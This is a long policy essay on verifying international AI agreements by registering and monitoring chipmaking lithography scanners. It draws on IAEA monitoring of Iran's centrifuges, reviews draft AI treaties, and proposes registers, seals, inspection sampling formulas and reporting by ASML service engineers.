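Iran reached the 2015 nuclear deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Before the deal took effect, Iran's main enrichment plant, at Natanz, had more than 16,000 centrifuges installed, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*. The deal's *Annex I*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), limited Iran to running 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, its oldest type, at Natanz for ten years. Iran could keep another 1,044 at the smaller Fordow plant but could not enrich uranium there for 15 years. It had to store the rest in Hall B at Natanz under continuous IAEA monitoring. According to Iran Watch, Iran removed about 10,000 IR-1 machines and 1,000 of the more advanced IR-2m from the Natanz cascades.

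Iran also had to store the pipework, valves and frequency inverters (the power supplies that set a centrifuge's speed) from the dismantled cascades, so a stolen centrifuge would have been of little use unless the thief stole this equipment too. The terms were harsher for one test cascade, where Iran had to remove the rotors and inject epoxy resin into the pipes.

The stored machines also served as spares. Iran could replace each broken IR-1 with a stored one, but only after the IAEA had confirmed the failure. Without that check, Iran could have declared a working centrifuge broken, carried it off and taken a replacement from Hall B. If the stock of spares fell to 500, Iran could make new IR-1s to keep it at that level.

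Watching 11,000 stored centrifuges would have achieved little if Iran could build others in secret. The deal therefore also covered two parts that are hard to make: rotor tubes, the thin-walled cylinders that spin, and bellows, the flexible joints that connect sections of a rotor. Iran had to give the IAEA a list of every tube and bellows it owned, including those inside finished centrifuges, and inspectors could number and count them. Iran also had to declare the machines that shape the tubes from metal or wind them from fibre, and the IAEA monitored those machines.

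| Under watch | Method | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz | Access to the buildings, daily on request | 15 years (the limit of 5,060 ran for 10) |
| Stored centrifuges, pipework and power supplies | Continuous monitoring, including seals and cameras | 15 years |
| Rotor tubes and bellows | Inventory, numbering, item counts, seals and cameras | 20 years |
| Machines that make rotor tubes and bellows | Declared locations and continuous monitoring | 20 years |

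### How the IAEA lost the record

The United States left the deal in May 2018. A year later Iran began to drop its commitments one by one, and on 23 February 2021 it stopped implementing them altogether. Under a stopgap arrangement the IAEA's cameras kept running, but Iran kept the recordings, as The Cipher Brief's *Analysis of Sept 2022 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2022) recounts. Inspectors were supposed to watch the footage later to fill the gap in their knowledge, which would work only if all of it survived.

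In June 2021 an attack damaged a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts, and Iran blamed Israel. On 4 September Iran let inspectors see the four cameras from the workshop. One was destroyed, another was badly damaged and two looked intact, according to Bloomberg (2021). The destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing. Iran told the IAEA that it was investigating whether the attackers had used the cameras. IAEA head Rafael Grossi categorically rejected the idea, according to Radio Farda's *آژانس*. A government that hosts foreign cameras in its chip fabs could voice the same suspicion after any act of sabotage.

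Iran allowed new cameras at Karaj in December 2021. The IAEA (2022) could not rule out that the workshop had made parts in the meantime. The Media Line's *Iran Operating Centrifuge Parts Workshop at Natanz, IAEA Says* reports that Iran had moved the production machines to Natanz by April 2022. By then, the IAEA had put cameras there as well.

That June the IAEA's board censured Iran, and Iran told the agency to remove its equipment. Over three days IAEA staff took down 27 cameras, the enrichment monitor at Natanz and a flow monitor at a heavy water plant, and stored them on site under IAEA seals (IAEA, 2022). For at least the next five months, no cameras were collecting footage for inspectors to review later (IAEA, 2022). Grossi said in September that if Iran returned to the deal, inspectors would have to establish whether the earlier recordings were complete and accurate, and that "even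 then, considerable challenges would remain" in confirming Iran's declared inventory of centrifuges (Jewish Press, 2022). Three years later, in the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), he reported that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge about the production and inventory of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and could not restore it.

The loss was permanent because Iran makes its own centrifuges. Inspectors can count every machine that Iran shows them, but only Iran knows how many it built while nobody was watching. Inspectors still visited the enrichment plants to monitor the uranium. Shortly before the strikes of June 2025, the three plants then in use held more than 20,000 centrifuges in 125 full-sized cascades. That was over three times the 6,104 centrifuges that the deal had left in the two main plants. Inspectors knew about these machines,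 but had no reliable figure for centrifuges that Iran had built and kept elsewhere.

An interruption in monitoring would do less damage to a count of scanners. Inspectors who returned to a fab after two years could identify missing machines by comparing serial numbers with ASML's and Nikon's sales records. They would find it much harder to determine what the scanners had printed in the meantime. The monitoring gap in Iran between February 2021 and the removal of the cameras lasted about 16 months. On the earlier estimate of 1.5 million large dies a year, one immersion scanner could print up to two million in that time.

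Chinese-made scanners are closer to the Iranian case, because no foreign company's sales records will include them. Inspectors would have to monitor production from the start, probably by tracking a few parts that are hard to make, such as projection lenses and wafer stages, and the equipment that makes those parts. If monitoring started late, inspectors would have to trust the maker's own count of the scanners it had built.

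### After the 2025 strikes

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. On the first day, Iran's foreign minister wrote to Grossi that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". By the end of the month, the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors. From satellite images, it concluded that the strikes had destroyed two buildings at Karaj and hit a centrifuge workshop at Isfahan and a building in Tehran where Iran made and tested advanced rotors. But nobody can tell from such images how many centrifuges were in the buildings, or how many Iran had already moved.

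Iran and the IAEA agreed in September 2025 on procedures for inspectors to return, but Iran cancelled the agreement that November. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026), Grossi reported that the agency could not provide any information on Iran's current centrifuge inventory or on whether Iran was still making centrifuges. He traced this to the agency's loss of access to the workshops in February 2021, more than four years before the first bombing.

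The situation had not improved by November 2026. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* (2026). The IAEA did not know the exact location of a fourth enrichment plant, which Iran had declared the day before the strikes of 2025, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reports that Iran, Russia and China said inspections could fully resume only once attacks and threats had ended and Iran had guarantees against new ones. Better seals and cameras would not have solved these problems. A political dispute could also interrupt access to scanners at any time, so a scanner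 agreement needs a procedure for recounting the machines once access resumes.

### What an intact seal shows

Anyone with a pair of pliers can remove a safeguards seal, but they cannot easily put it back without leaving signs. Before attaching a seal, inspectors have to check what is behind it, since an intact seal only means that whatever they found that day is still there.

The IAEA has used its metal cap seal since the 1960s. An inspector threads a wire around the item, brings the ends together in a small metal base and snaps a copper cap over it. At the next visit the inspector looks for damage, cuts the wire and sends the seal to headquarters, where staff check the unique markings inside the cap and base to confirm that it is the original, as the IAEA's *Small device big effect* explains. The result comes only after the visit, and a broken seal doesn't show when it was broken. The agency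 uses about 20,000 metal seals a year and uses each one only once, according to the IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards*.

The COBRA seal replaces the wire with a cable of many optical fibres. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random, so light shining through the cable produces a pattern unique to that seal. The inspector can check the seal on the spot by photographing the pattern and comparing it with a picture from the day of installation. According to the IAEA, about 2,000 are used each year, typically alongside metal seals for greater reliability.

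Electronic seals also use a loop of optical fibre, but they monitor the light in it and record the time of each opening and closing. Inspectors can read the record remotely and can link the seal to a video system. This makes electronic seals the best choice for anything that people have a legitimate reason to open. Researchers have defeated several kinds of seal in tests, which is one reason to combine different types and add a camera.

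The cameras have to protect their recordings. The current IAEA model has a tamper-indicating housing and a battery that can run it for long periods without outside power. According to the IAEA, three layers of cryptography protect the images, and an inner casing that reacts to tampering protects the optical sensor and the encryption keys. This would make it very hard for an operator to substitute old footage for new. But the cryptography doesn't help if someone destroys the recording, as happened at Karaj. Inspectors then know that footage is missing but cannot tell what it showed.

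### A scanner in storage

The IAEA designed this equipment for nuclear sites, so its use on a scanner has to be worked out from how scanners are built and maintained. Storage is the simplest case and the one most like Hall B. Inspectors would check each module's serial number, watch the owner pack it, and seal the crates. An EUV machine fills 40 freight containers, so one scanner could need dozens of seals, but inspectors could check them all in a day. A camera covering the warehouse door would record closed crates and very little that is secret.

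Sensitive optics must stay clean and dry even in storage, so the owner may have to open some crates or supply them with gas. Electronic seals on those crates would record each opening. The owner will also want to use parts from the stored machine to repair others, and the rule for broken IR-1s would work here. An inspector would confirm that a module has failed before the owner replaces it with a stored one. The owner would then put the failed module in the sealed store or destroy it in front of the inspector.

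Iran stored power supplies and pipework separately, and owners could do the same with a stored scanner's projection optics, keeping them in a different building or, better still, a different country. A thief who took the crates would then have a machine that cannot print. Few owners would accept anything like the epoxy resin, because it would ruin a machine that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

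### An idle scanner in a fab

An idle scanner is still installed among the other tools needed to make chips, and its owner will probably want to keep it powered and at a stable temperature so that it can restart quickly. Sealing the whole machine would prevent routine maintenance. Inspectors could instead seal the openings for masks and wafers, and the panels that give another way in. Intact seals would show that the scanner had printed nothing, even if engineers had worked on its pumps and cooling.

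Electronic seals would also let inspectors judge whether an opening matters. Suppose the wafer entrance of an immersion scanner is open for two hours. At 275 wafers an hour, the machine could make 550 exposures. A 7 nm chip needs 34 patterning steps, so 550 exposures are enough for about 16 finished wafers, or fewer than 500 good large dies. The fab would also have to spread those two hours over dozens of separate openings, because each wafer goes to other tools between exposures. Inspectors could reasonably accept an occasional long opening if the fab explains it, and look much harder at a regular series of short ones.

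The clean room limits the choice of equipment. Cutting a seal's wire sheds metal particles. Copper is a particular problem because it spreads through silicon and ruins transistors, so fabs keep it away from wafers until the wiring stages. Many would refuse a copper-capped seal next to a scanner. A fibre-optic seal with a plastic body would be easier to accept. Cameras would need wipeable housings without fans, which stir up dust. They would also have to work under the yellow light fabs use around scanners because the photoresist reacts to blue and ultraviolet.

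### A running scanner

Seals are least useful on a scanner in normal operation, because inspectors can't tell from an intact seal what pattern is on the mask. Seals can still help show that the machine has all its modules.

Maintenance makes even this difficult. Engineers have to open a running scanner regularly to clean, adjust and replace parts. If inspectors sealed four panels on each of the 343 immersion scanners in the CTS count, and engineers opened each panel once a month, inspectors would have to fit about 16,500 new seals a year, not far below the 20,000 metal seals the IAEA uses worldwide. They would also have to arrive promptly each time, or the scanner would run without seals or stand idle. Electronic seals can be closed again after each opening, so they wouldn't need replacing, but someone would still have to account for about 16,500 openings a year.

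It would be more practical to seal a few modules that engineers rarely disturb. The projection optics suit this better than the light source, which wears out and needs frequent work. They are extremely hard to make and normally stay in place for years. The IAEA already seals bolts to show that nobody has moved the equipment they hold, and it could seal the bolts that hold the optics to the frame in the same way. If engineers had to undo them once a year, which is probably an overestimate, the 343 scanners would need 343 new seals a year. In an EUV machine the seal would have to go outside the vacuum chamber, since plastics and adhesives give off vapours that can contaminate the mirrors.

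A seal around the whole machine would add little. Nobody can carry off a scanner unnoticed between two visits to a busy fab, and the next service would break the seal. Someone is more likely to remove the optics through an open panel and leave the rest of the machine in place, which a broken seal on the optics would reveal.

Cameras near running scanners would meet more resistance than seals. Footage of wafer carriers arriving and leaving would let a rival estimate a fab's output, and the camera might also record the inside of ASML's machine whenever an engineer opened a panel. The Iranian deal required the IAEA to take "every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets", but a chipmaker will be more comfortable if the camera never records them. The camera could instead be placed at the freight lift or the equipment door. Projection optics are too heavy to carry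 by hand, so a camera there would probably record their removal without showing how the fab works. It would not detect undeclared wafers, which leave in the same carriers as all the others.

Such a system looks inexpensive next to the value of the machines. The IAEA estimated that monitoring the Iran deal and using the wider inspection rights of the additional protocol would cost €9.2 million a year in 2021 (IAEA 2021) and €10.4 million in 2025. Spread over 343 scanners, the 2025 estimate would be about €30,000 a year for each, while an NXT:1980i costs more than $70 million. The comparison is loose because the IAEA's budget for Iran also covered work on uranium ore and heavy water, and it leaves out any production that fabs would lose during visits.

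The parties would also have to decide where the data goes. Under the Iranian deal, electronic seals could report their status to inspectors within a nuclear site, and instruments could send readings to an IAEA office there. A fab might accept this arrangement because the data would stay in the building. But if the host government shut the inspectors out, it would also hold the data, as Iran did after February 2021. A compromise would be to keep the images in the fab and send out only a short encrypted message every few hours to confirm that each seal is closed and each camera is working. If the messages stopped, the verification body would know the same day, whereas inspectors at Karaj waited more than two months to see what was left of the cameras.

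## Draft AI treaties and a register of lithography machines

Inspectors first need a list of machines, because they can seal, film or count a scanner only if they know it exists. No international body keeps such a list. Since 2023, researchers have published several outlines of AI agreements, most of which would list AI chips. Four also discuss the machines that make the chips, but they do not specify how inspectors would account for the scanners that fabs already own.

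### What the drafts say

Only one of the four, a hypothetical agreement that Baker described in 2023, would make states declare the machines they hold. Each state would report to an international organisation the "existence, locations, technical specifications, and unique identifiers" of its cutting-edge AI chips "and of the machines that make them", and keep the information up to date. Fabs, their suppliers and the sites that destroy old equipment would all have to report. To catch a fab with an undeclared machine, inspectors would look for secret rooms, monitor the fab's purchases and watch its gates for machines or parts coming in. Baker offers the agreement as an illustration, not a policy suggestion, and doesn't say which machines it would cover.

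*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes that inspectors could use a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to "bound the number of chips that are possible to produce" there. That bound would be very loose. On the earlier estimates, a fab with ten immersion scanners could make from 3.4 million to 15 million large dies a year, so a scanner count would rarely contradict the fab's declared output. The paper also notes that a fab could hide some of its manufacturing capability from inspectors.

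In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say that tracking critical components "such as EUV lithography machines" could probably "prevent covert chip production for years". Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. They propose that key firms register their production facilities, document each transfer along the supply chain and open their inventories to audits. Their register would list facilities, though, and they name only EUV scanners. They warn that tracking would lose its value if someone found another way to make chips, perhaps with the help of advanced AI.

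*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI, contains the most detailed text, a full draft treaty. It makes the United States and China the first members of an Executive Council and sets up a technical body, the CTB, to coordinate inspections. Article II defines "AI chip manufacturing equipment" as equipment used to make AI chips, with examples ranging from lithography and etching machines to the tools that test and package finished chips. Article VI forbids parties to sell or transfer this equipment "except as authorized and tracked by the CTB", though the treaty's rules for chips go much further.

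| | AI chips | Chipmaking equipment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First list | Within 120 days, with location, type, quantity and any serial numbers, for clusters above the power of 16 Nvidia H100s | None |
| Updates | At least every 90 days | None |
| Transfers between parties | 14 days' notice; approval is the default for sales | Only if the whole Executive Council agrees |
| Transfers to outsiders | Refusal is the default | Refusal is the default |
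| Disposal | A broken chip counts as working until the technical body certifies its destruction | No rule for single machines; the body oversees the closure of a monitored factory |

The draft is stricter about transfers of equipment than of chips because chips are useful for only a few years, while a factory can make them for much longer. Scher and colleagues worry that a state could join, build up its chip production and then withdraw. A state that already had hundreds of scanners when it joined could do the same, but Articles V and VI don't require anyone to list them.

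The definition of equipment also has a loophole, because it depends on what a machine is used for and Article VI doesn't restrict trade between parties in equipment for other advanced chips. The same scanner can print AI chips and phone chips, so a seller could plausibly describe almost any immersion scanner as phone-chip equipment. Listing the scanners by model in an annex would close this gap. Another gap is that monitoring ends once the technical body has overseen a fab's closure, even though the scanners may still work. It would be safer to follow the IAEA's rule that a closed enrichment plant still counts as capable until inspectors confirm otherwise.

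Later work has also concentrated on chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including all of those above except Baker's. Seven include a register of chip locations, three fab inspections and two export controls on fab equipment. The comparison has no category for a register of lithography machines. Two of the eight proposals are long technical reports. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) deals mainly with checking what data centres compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) would track chip production and register chips, according to the comparison.

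Koopmanschap and Barten say that tracking chipmaking equipment would help, but mainly in the future. They think a secret fab that makes frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to build today, but will become more feasible as dangerous AI needs less computing power. Tracking machines is useful sooner than they suggest, because a state doesn't need a secret fab if it can put one undeclared scanner into a fab that inspectors already know about.

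In 2026, a public debate in the Netherlands concerned who should be allowed to buy scanners. Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten argued in the newspaper De Volkskrant that ASML should sell its most advanced machines only to organisations that respect the rule of law and develop AI safely under democratic control. Their main target was Elon Musk's planned chip venture, Terafab. Van Gerven (2026) replied in *You can’t address AI’s risks by banning ASML’s exports* that only international agreements could put meaningful limits on AI. A rule for buyers would not affect machines that ASML has already delivered.

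### What a register would record

A register of scanners could borrow most of the MIRI draft's rules for chips. The main difference is that engineers replace parts of a scanner throughout its life, while a chip stays the same until someone destroys it, so the register would need separate entries for a scanner's main modules.

Suppose a fab declares two broken immersion scanners, one with damaged projection optics and the other with a failed wafer stage. Their good parts would make one working machine. A list of scanners would show only two machines out of use, while a list of modules would also show the good optics and the good stage, so inspectors would know to look for them. The register needs to include spare modules in the maker's warehouses and repair shops for the same reason.

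| Field | Contents | Checked against | Who sees it besides the verification body |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | Maker, model, serial number, year built | Maker's delivery records | Host state and maker |
| Configuration | Upgrades that change speed or precision | Maker's orders | Host state and maker |
| Modules | Serial numbers of the light source, illumination optics, projection optics, mask stage and wafer stage | Maker's build and repair records | Host state and maker |
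| Location | Site, building, position on the fab floor | Inspection | Host state |
| Control | Owner, operator, any leasing company or lender with a claim on the machine | Contracts | Host state |
| Status | In transit, being installed, running, idle, stored, dismantled or destroyed | Seals and inspection | Host state |
| History | Earlier owners, sites and changes of status | Previous entries, customs records | Host state |
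| Verification | Last check, seals fitted, open questions | The body's own files | Host state |

Other governments would see yearly totals for each country and type of scanner, the number of machines that inspectors had checked, and any discrepancy that the host state hadn't explained in time. The register wouldn't include the number of wafers a scanner exposes, because that is much more commercially sensitive and inspectors don't need it to establish whether a machine is missing.

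A metal plate with a serial number is easy to move to another machine. Inspectors could also photograph small marks on the scanner's frame and optics housing at the first inspection and check them at later ones, much as IAEA staff compare the markings inside a returned seal. Copying those marks would be far harder than moving a plate.

The register would be small compared with the number of AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to an owner. Nobody has published a world total for immersion scanners, but if there were 2,500 EUV and immersion machines, and the register listed each machine and five of its modules, it would have 15,000 entries, or fewer than one for every thousand chips.

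A register entry soon goes out of date unless fabs and makers must report changes. In the list below, the 14 days' notice for transfers comes from the MIRI draft, and the other time limits are illustrative.

| Event | Who reports it | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery of a new scanner | Maker and buyer | 14 days before shipping, and on arrival |
| Sale, lease or move to another site | Sender and receiver | 14 days before shipping, and on arrival |
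| Move within a fab | Fab | Within a week |
| Replacement of a listed module | Fab and whoever did the work | Within a week, saying where the old module went |
| Storage, dismantling or restart | Fab | One week before |
| Change of owner without a move, as in a merger or bankruptcy | Old and new owners | Within two weeks |
| Theft, fire or unexplained absence | Fab | Within a day |
| Destruction | Owner | One month before, so that an inspector can attend |

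Two parties report each delivery, relocation, module replacement and change of owner, so both would have to cooperate to make a false report. If a maker reported shipping a projection lens to a fab that never reported its arrival, the body would notice the mismatch within days. This protection is weak when a chipmaker services its own scanners or buys from a maker under the same government's control.

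Baker suggests that a compulsory storage period could replace witnessed destruction for old chips, because the chips would be obsolete by the time it ended. That wouldn't work well for scanners, which stay useful for much longer. The body would do better to insist on destroying the optics and stages in front of an inspector, and could let the owner sell the remaining parts.

### The first inventory

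The body would build the register by comparing two sets of records that different people compiled for different purposes. ASML and Nikon would supply the serial number, model, first customer and delivery date of every scanner the agreement covers, along with any later moves or retirements they know of. Fabs, dealers and warehouses would all declare to their governments what they held on the same fixed date, and the governments would pass the declarations to the body. If the dates differed, a scanner moving between fabs might appear in both declarations or in neither.

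If the parties adopted the MIRI draft's deadline for chips, they would have 120 days. The body would then match the serial numbers, with four possible results.

| Result | Likely explanations | What the body does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both records agree | The machine never moved, or the maker moved it | Inspects it and photographs its marks |
| Both list the machine, at different sites | Resale, or a move within a company | Asks for the sale or transport documents |
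| Only the maker lists it | Scrapped, exported, taken apart or hidden | Traces it from owner to owner, starting with the first |
| Only a fab lists it | Import from another country, a new maker, or a typing error | Searches other countries' records and reads the serial number on site |

According to the CTS estimate, Chinese-owned fabs had imported 343 immersion scanners by early 2026. Suppose the fabs declare 326 machines, and 318 of these match the makers' records. That leaves 25 delivered machines undeclared and eight declared machines that the makers don't list as deliveries to those fabs. Inspectors check the serial numbers on the eight and find that three had been mistyped, so only 22 delivered machines are still missing from the declaration. The other five came second-hand from foreign-owned fabs. Of the 22, the fabs can show inspectors 11 that have been dismantled, seven appear in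 other countries' declarations, and the last four are accounted for only by a scrap dealer's invoice.

If those four machines still worked, they could make between 1.4 million and 6 million large dies a year. Under the MIRI draft's rule for chips, the body would treat them as working until it had certified their destruction, but it can't certify destruction that happened eight years before the agreement. It could ask for surviving parts, the dealer's records and the date when the maker last serviced each machine. Some old machines will probably remain unexplained even in entirely honest countries. The parties should agree beforehand on what evidence they will accept for machines scrapped long ago, because otherwise the first inventory could begin with accusations. They could also promise not to punish anyone for a machine declared late but within the 120 days, which would give fabs a reason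 to report forgotten equipment.

This comparison is only as accurate as the makers' records. In 2026, the United States questioned ASML's list of EUV machines. A delivery record also shows the first buyer reliably but later owners less so, so the physical check has to follow soon after the paperwork.

### How many machines to inspect

Once the register exists, inspectors have to decide how many entries to check on each round. The exact formula for the chance of finding a missing machine is awkward to solve for the size of the sample, but there is a good approximation:

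n = N(1 − β^(1/r))

N is the number of machines declared, r is the number missing, β is the accepted chance of detecting none of the missing machines, and n is the number to check. If inspectors choose n of the N machines at random, the chance that they don't select a given missing machine is about 1 − n/N, and the chance that they select none of the r missing machines is about (1 − n/N)^r. Setting this second probability equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

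The table below uses ASML's 314 EUV machines in use, the 343 immersion scanners in the CTS count, and 1,400 machines, roughly ASML's total for China in 2023. The last figure includes measuring tools, so it gives only a rough idea of the workload if an agreement also covered the older DUV types.

| Declared machines (N) | Missing (r) | Checks for 90% confidence (β = 0.1) | Checks for 95% confidence (β = 0.05) |
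| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 314 | 1 | 283 | 299 |
| 314 | 10 | 65 | 82 |
| 343 | 1 | 309 | 326 |
| 343 | 10 | 71 | 89 |
| 1,400 | 1 | 1,260 | 1,330 |
| 1,400 | 10 | 288 | 363 |

Finding at least one of ten missing machines among 1,400 takes about as many checks as finding a single missing machine among 314. The number of missing machines affects the work required more than the size of the fleet does. Baker similarly says of chips that random sampling works well when a violation involves many items and the total isn't vastly larger than that number. If 1% of 100,000 chips are missing, 230 checks give a 90% chance of finding that at least one is gone. With scanners, however, one missing machine can matter, and sampling saves hardly any work when only one is missing.

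Random sampling may not save much travel either. If 25 fabs shared the 343 immersion scanners equally, a random sample of 71 would include at least one scanner in about 24 of the fabs, so inspectors would still have to visit nearly all of them. Once they were dressed for the clean room, checking all 14 machines instead of three would add a few hours. Visiting all 25 fabs every three months would take 100 visits a year, whereas the IAEA carries out about 2,900 field inspections a year, according to Baker.

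The formula also assumes that inspectors always notice if a machine they check is missing. If a fab puts a dummy or a stripped shell in its place and inspectors recognise the deception only 90% of the time, dividing n by 0.9 corrects for this. For one missing EUV machine, the result is 314, the entire fleet. Even checking every machine would then give only 90% confidence, so reading the module numbers carefully would help more than any change to the sample.

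If inspectors can check only part of the fleet in each round, they should choose the machines at random each time. A fixed rota covering a quarter of the fleet every three months would reach every scanner within a year, but a fab would know that it could remove a machine inspected in January without detection until the following January. With a fresh random draw each quarter, inspectors would need to check about 44% of the fleet per round, or 151 of 343 scanners, to have a 90% chance of finding one missing machine within the year.

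Inspectors cannot use any of these samples to find a scanner that was never on the register. To find one, they depend on the makers' records, the search Baker describes for hidden rooms and extra machines, and tips from intelligence agencies or employees.

### Secrecy, outsiders and new makers

Chipmakers have good reason to keep their equipment lists private, because a rival who knew how many scanners a fab had, and which were due to arrive in two weeks, could estimate its future output. The module entries would show how often each part fails, which is sensitive for the machines' makers. ASML already knows most of this about its own machines, so the new risk comes from governments and from leaks at the verification body.

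Letting only the body's own staff see the register would reduce this risk, but the United States and China may not accept that. Under the MIRI draft, both are expected to run their own verification efforts alongside the technical body, which would share information about declared AI training runs with them. If the body shared scanner records in the same way, each government would receive a list of the equipment in the other's fabs, and in those of Taiwan and South Korea if they took part. A compromise would be to let national experts work inside the body and examine entries there without taking copies.

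An agreement between the United States and China alone would lack the most important records, which ASML and Nikon hold. The Netherlands and Japan would have to join, or at least order the two companies to cooperate. The MIRI draft gives them little encouragement to do so, because every transfer of AI chipmaking equipment between parties needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, which at first means both Washington and Beijing. At ASML's 2025 rate of shipments, either government could block any of about 180 EUV and immersion sales a year. A register needs only notice of each transfer, so the parties could require notice without giving anyone a veto.

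Taiwan poses a different problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips but many states don't recognise it. Scher and colleagues point to a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it allows IAEA inspections under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States. If a state refused any arrangement, the register could still list the scanners that makers had delivered to it and mark them as unverified. Other parties would then know how many machines were outside the system, though not what had happened to them.

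With a new, state-owned maker such as Shanghai Aishengna, inspectors would have to rely on the company's own count of the scanners it had built. They could check that count with a method from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors stay at the gates of former missile factories, weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile, and X-ray some of them. A scanner is also too large to leave in a car, so a permanent team at the factory gate could count complete machines without seeing the production line. The team would have more trouble counting scanners that left as separate modules in ordinary lorries.

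The MIRI draft might prevent any new makers of lithography machines from emerging, since Article VIII restricts research into "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips". China would have to give up its effort to replace foreign scanners while ASML kept its existing designs, so China would probably demand something substantial in return.

### A list of targets

An enemy with an accurate register would know exactly what to bomb or sabotage. Scher and colleagues treat this partly as an advantage. In their notes on AI chips, they write that consolidated assets are "easier to surveil and disable if necessary", and they expect the threat of such action to deter states from breaking the agreement. But the same threat might make a government unwilling to hand over a complete list. Iran's experience in 2025 and 2026, when attacks on its nuclear sites ended most inspections, will make this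 concern harder to dismiss.

An attacker would learn little about working fabs from the register. Their locations are already public, and a strike that disabled the power supply or the clean room would stop production even if the attacker didn't know where each scanner stood. The register could reveal more about stored machines and spare optics, which may be in ordinary warehouses that nobody outside the company could identify. A country would need them to rebuild after an attack.

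States have accepted similar risks before. Under the 1991 START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their declared strategic arms in a classified agreement. Each had thousands of warheads and could retaliate, which protected the sites they disclosed, but the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan have no nuclear weapons of their own. Harack and colleagues describe the general problem as a trade-off in which states believe the openness needed to prove compliance makes them less secure.

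A state could use cryptography to declare its machines without disclosing every location. It would give the body all the serial numbers openly, so that the body could match them with the makers' records. It would keep each location in a separate file and hand over only the file's fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents. When inspectors selected a machine, the state would open that machine's file, and the body would recompute the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had changed the recorded location since the declaration. Each file would also need some random text, because otherwise an outsider could compute the fingerprints of likely addresses and look for a match.

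The protection this gives depends on how many locations inspectors open. If the parties could tolerate ten missing machines, inspectors would open 71 of 343 locations in each round, and most stored scanners would stay hidden at any given time. Detecting a single missing machine would require them to open at least 309, and the body would soon hold almost the complete list that the files were meant to conceal.

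## ASML's service engineers inside customers' fabs

ASML's field service engineers install, maintain and repair scanners inside customers' fabs, so they already see where each scanner stands, which a fab might hesitate to show inspectors. If ASML had to report what its engineers find, a verification body could learn of a missing machine or a swapped module between its own visits. How much it would learn depends on which scanners ASML still services and how much of the work each fab gives to ASML.

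### The size of the service force

ASML has around 10,000 customer support employees, according to its *Customer support*, out of a workforce of more than 44,000. Some are applications specialists, who help chipmakers adjust scanners to their products, so fewer than 10,000 people repair machines. According to a recruitment page, ASML's *Customer Support*, the support employees work on more than 5,000 lithography machines, or about one for every two employees.

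ASML's local branches look after the machines in their own regions, according to *Field Service Engineer* (2026), an advertisement for a job on the company's inspection tools. ASML lists sites in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen in China; Hsinchu, Tainan and Linkou in Taiwan; Hwaseong in South Korea; and the American chipmaking towns of Chandler and Hillsboro.

A fab support team handles everyday work on the machines. When it can't solve a problem, it turns to technical support engineers, who also help with complex repairs and monitor the machines' condition, according to ASML's *Technical Support Engineer EUV*. Some of these engineers concentrate on one customer. ASML's *Technical Support Generalist* advertises a post at Intel's Chandler site for someone who will learn both EUV and DUV machines. That person would get to know many of the site's machines, while a specialist who came for one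 difficult repair might see only one.

Service and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of ASML's sales. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* attributes part of the 26% increase over 2024 to EUV upgrades, so the total overstates what fabs pay for maintenance. According to the full annual report (ASML, 2025), about 14% of sales, or €4.6 billion, came from a category that includes warranties, service contracts and work that restores or improves machines. Spare parts sold on their own made up 0.2%, or roughly €65 million. Most customers therefore seem to buy labour as well as parts, although some service contracts supply only parts and probably fall in the larger category.

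The service business is still growing. Service and upgrades brought in €5.25 billion in the first half of 2026, or 29% of sales, based on figures in ASML (2026). Fabs have a strong reason to let engineers in quickly, because a stopped machine can cost them thousands of euros a minute.

### What engineers learn at each visit

ASML tests most scanners in its factory before shipping them. After installation, it tests each machine again in the customer's fab, in a "site acceptance test". This test is a good starting point for a register of machines because it gives both ASML and the fab evidence that a particular machine works in a particular place. The results could also help identify the machine later. Each set of projection optics has its own slight imperfections, so a later measurement might reveal a swap even if someone had moved the serial number plate.

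Engineers will soon do more of these installations. ASML can build about 65 standard EUV and 130 immersion scanners in 2026 and plans to raise both figures by 30% for 2027, to a total of about 250 machines a year.

The table below lists the work engineers do at each stage of a scanner's life. The types of work come from ASML's documents, and the last column lists what engineers could hardly avoid learning while doing it.

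| Visit | Work | What engineers learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Installation | Assembling the modules and connecting them to the fab's supplies | Serial numbers of the scanner and its modules, building, floor position, neighbouring tools |
| Site acceptance test | Measuring speed and precision | Initial performance, and the date when the machine could first print |
| Scheduled maintenance | Cleaning, adjusting and replacing worn parts | That the machine is still there, its running hours and its condition |
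| Repair | Finding the fault and replacing parts | Which modules went in and came out, and how long the machine stood idle |
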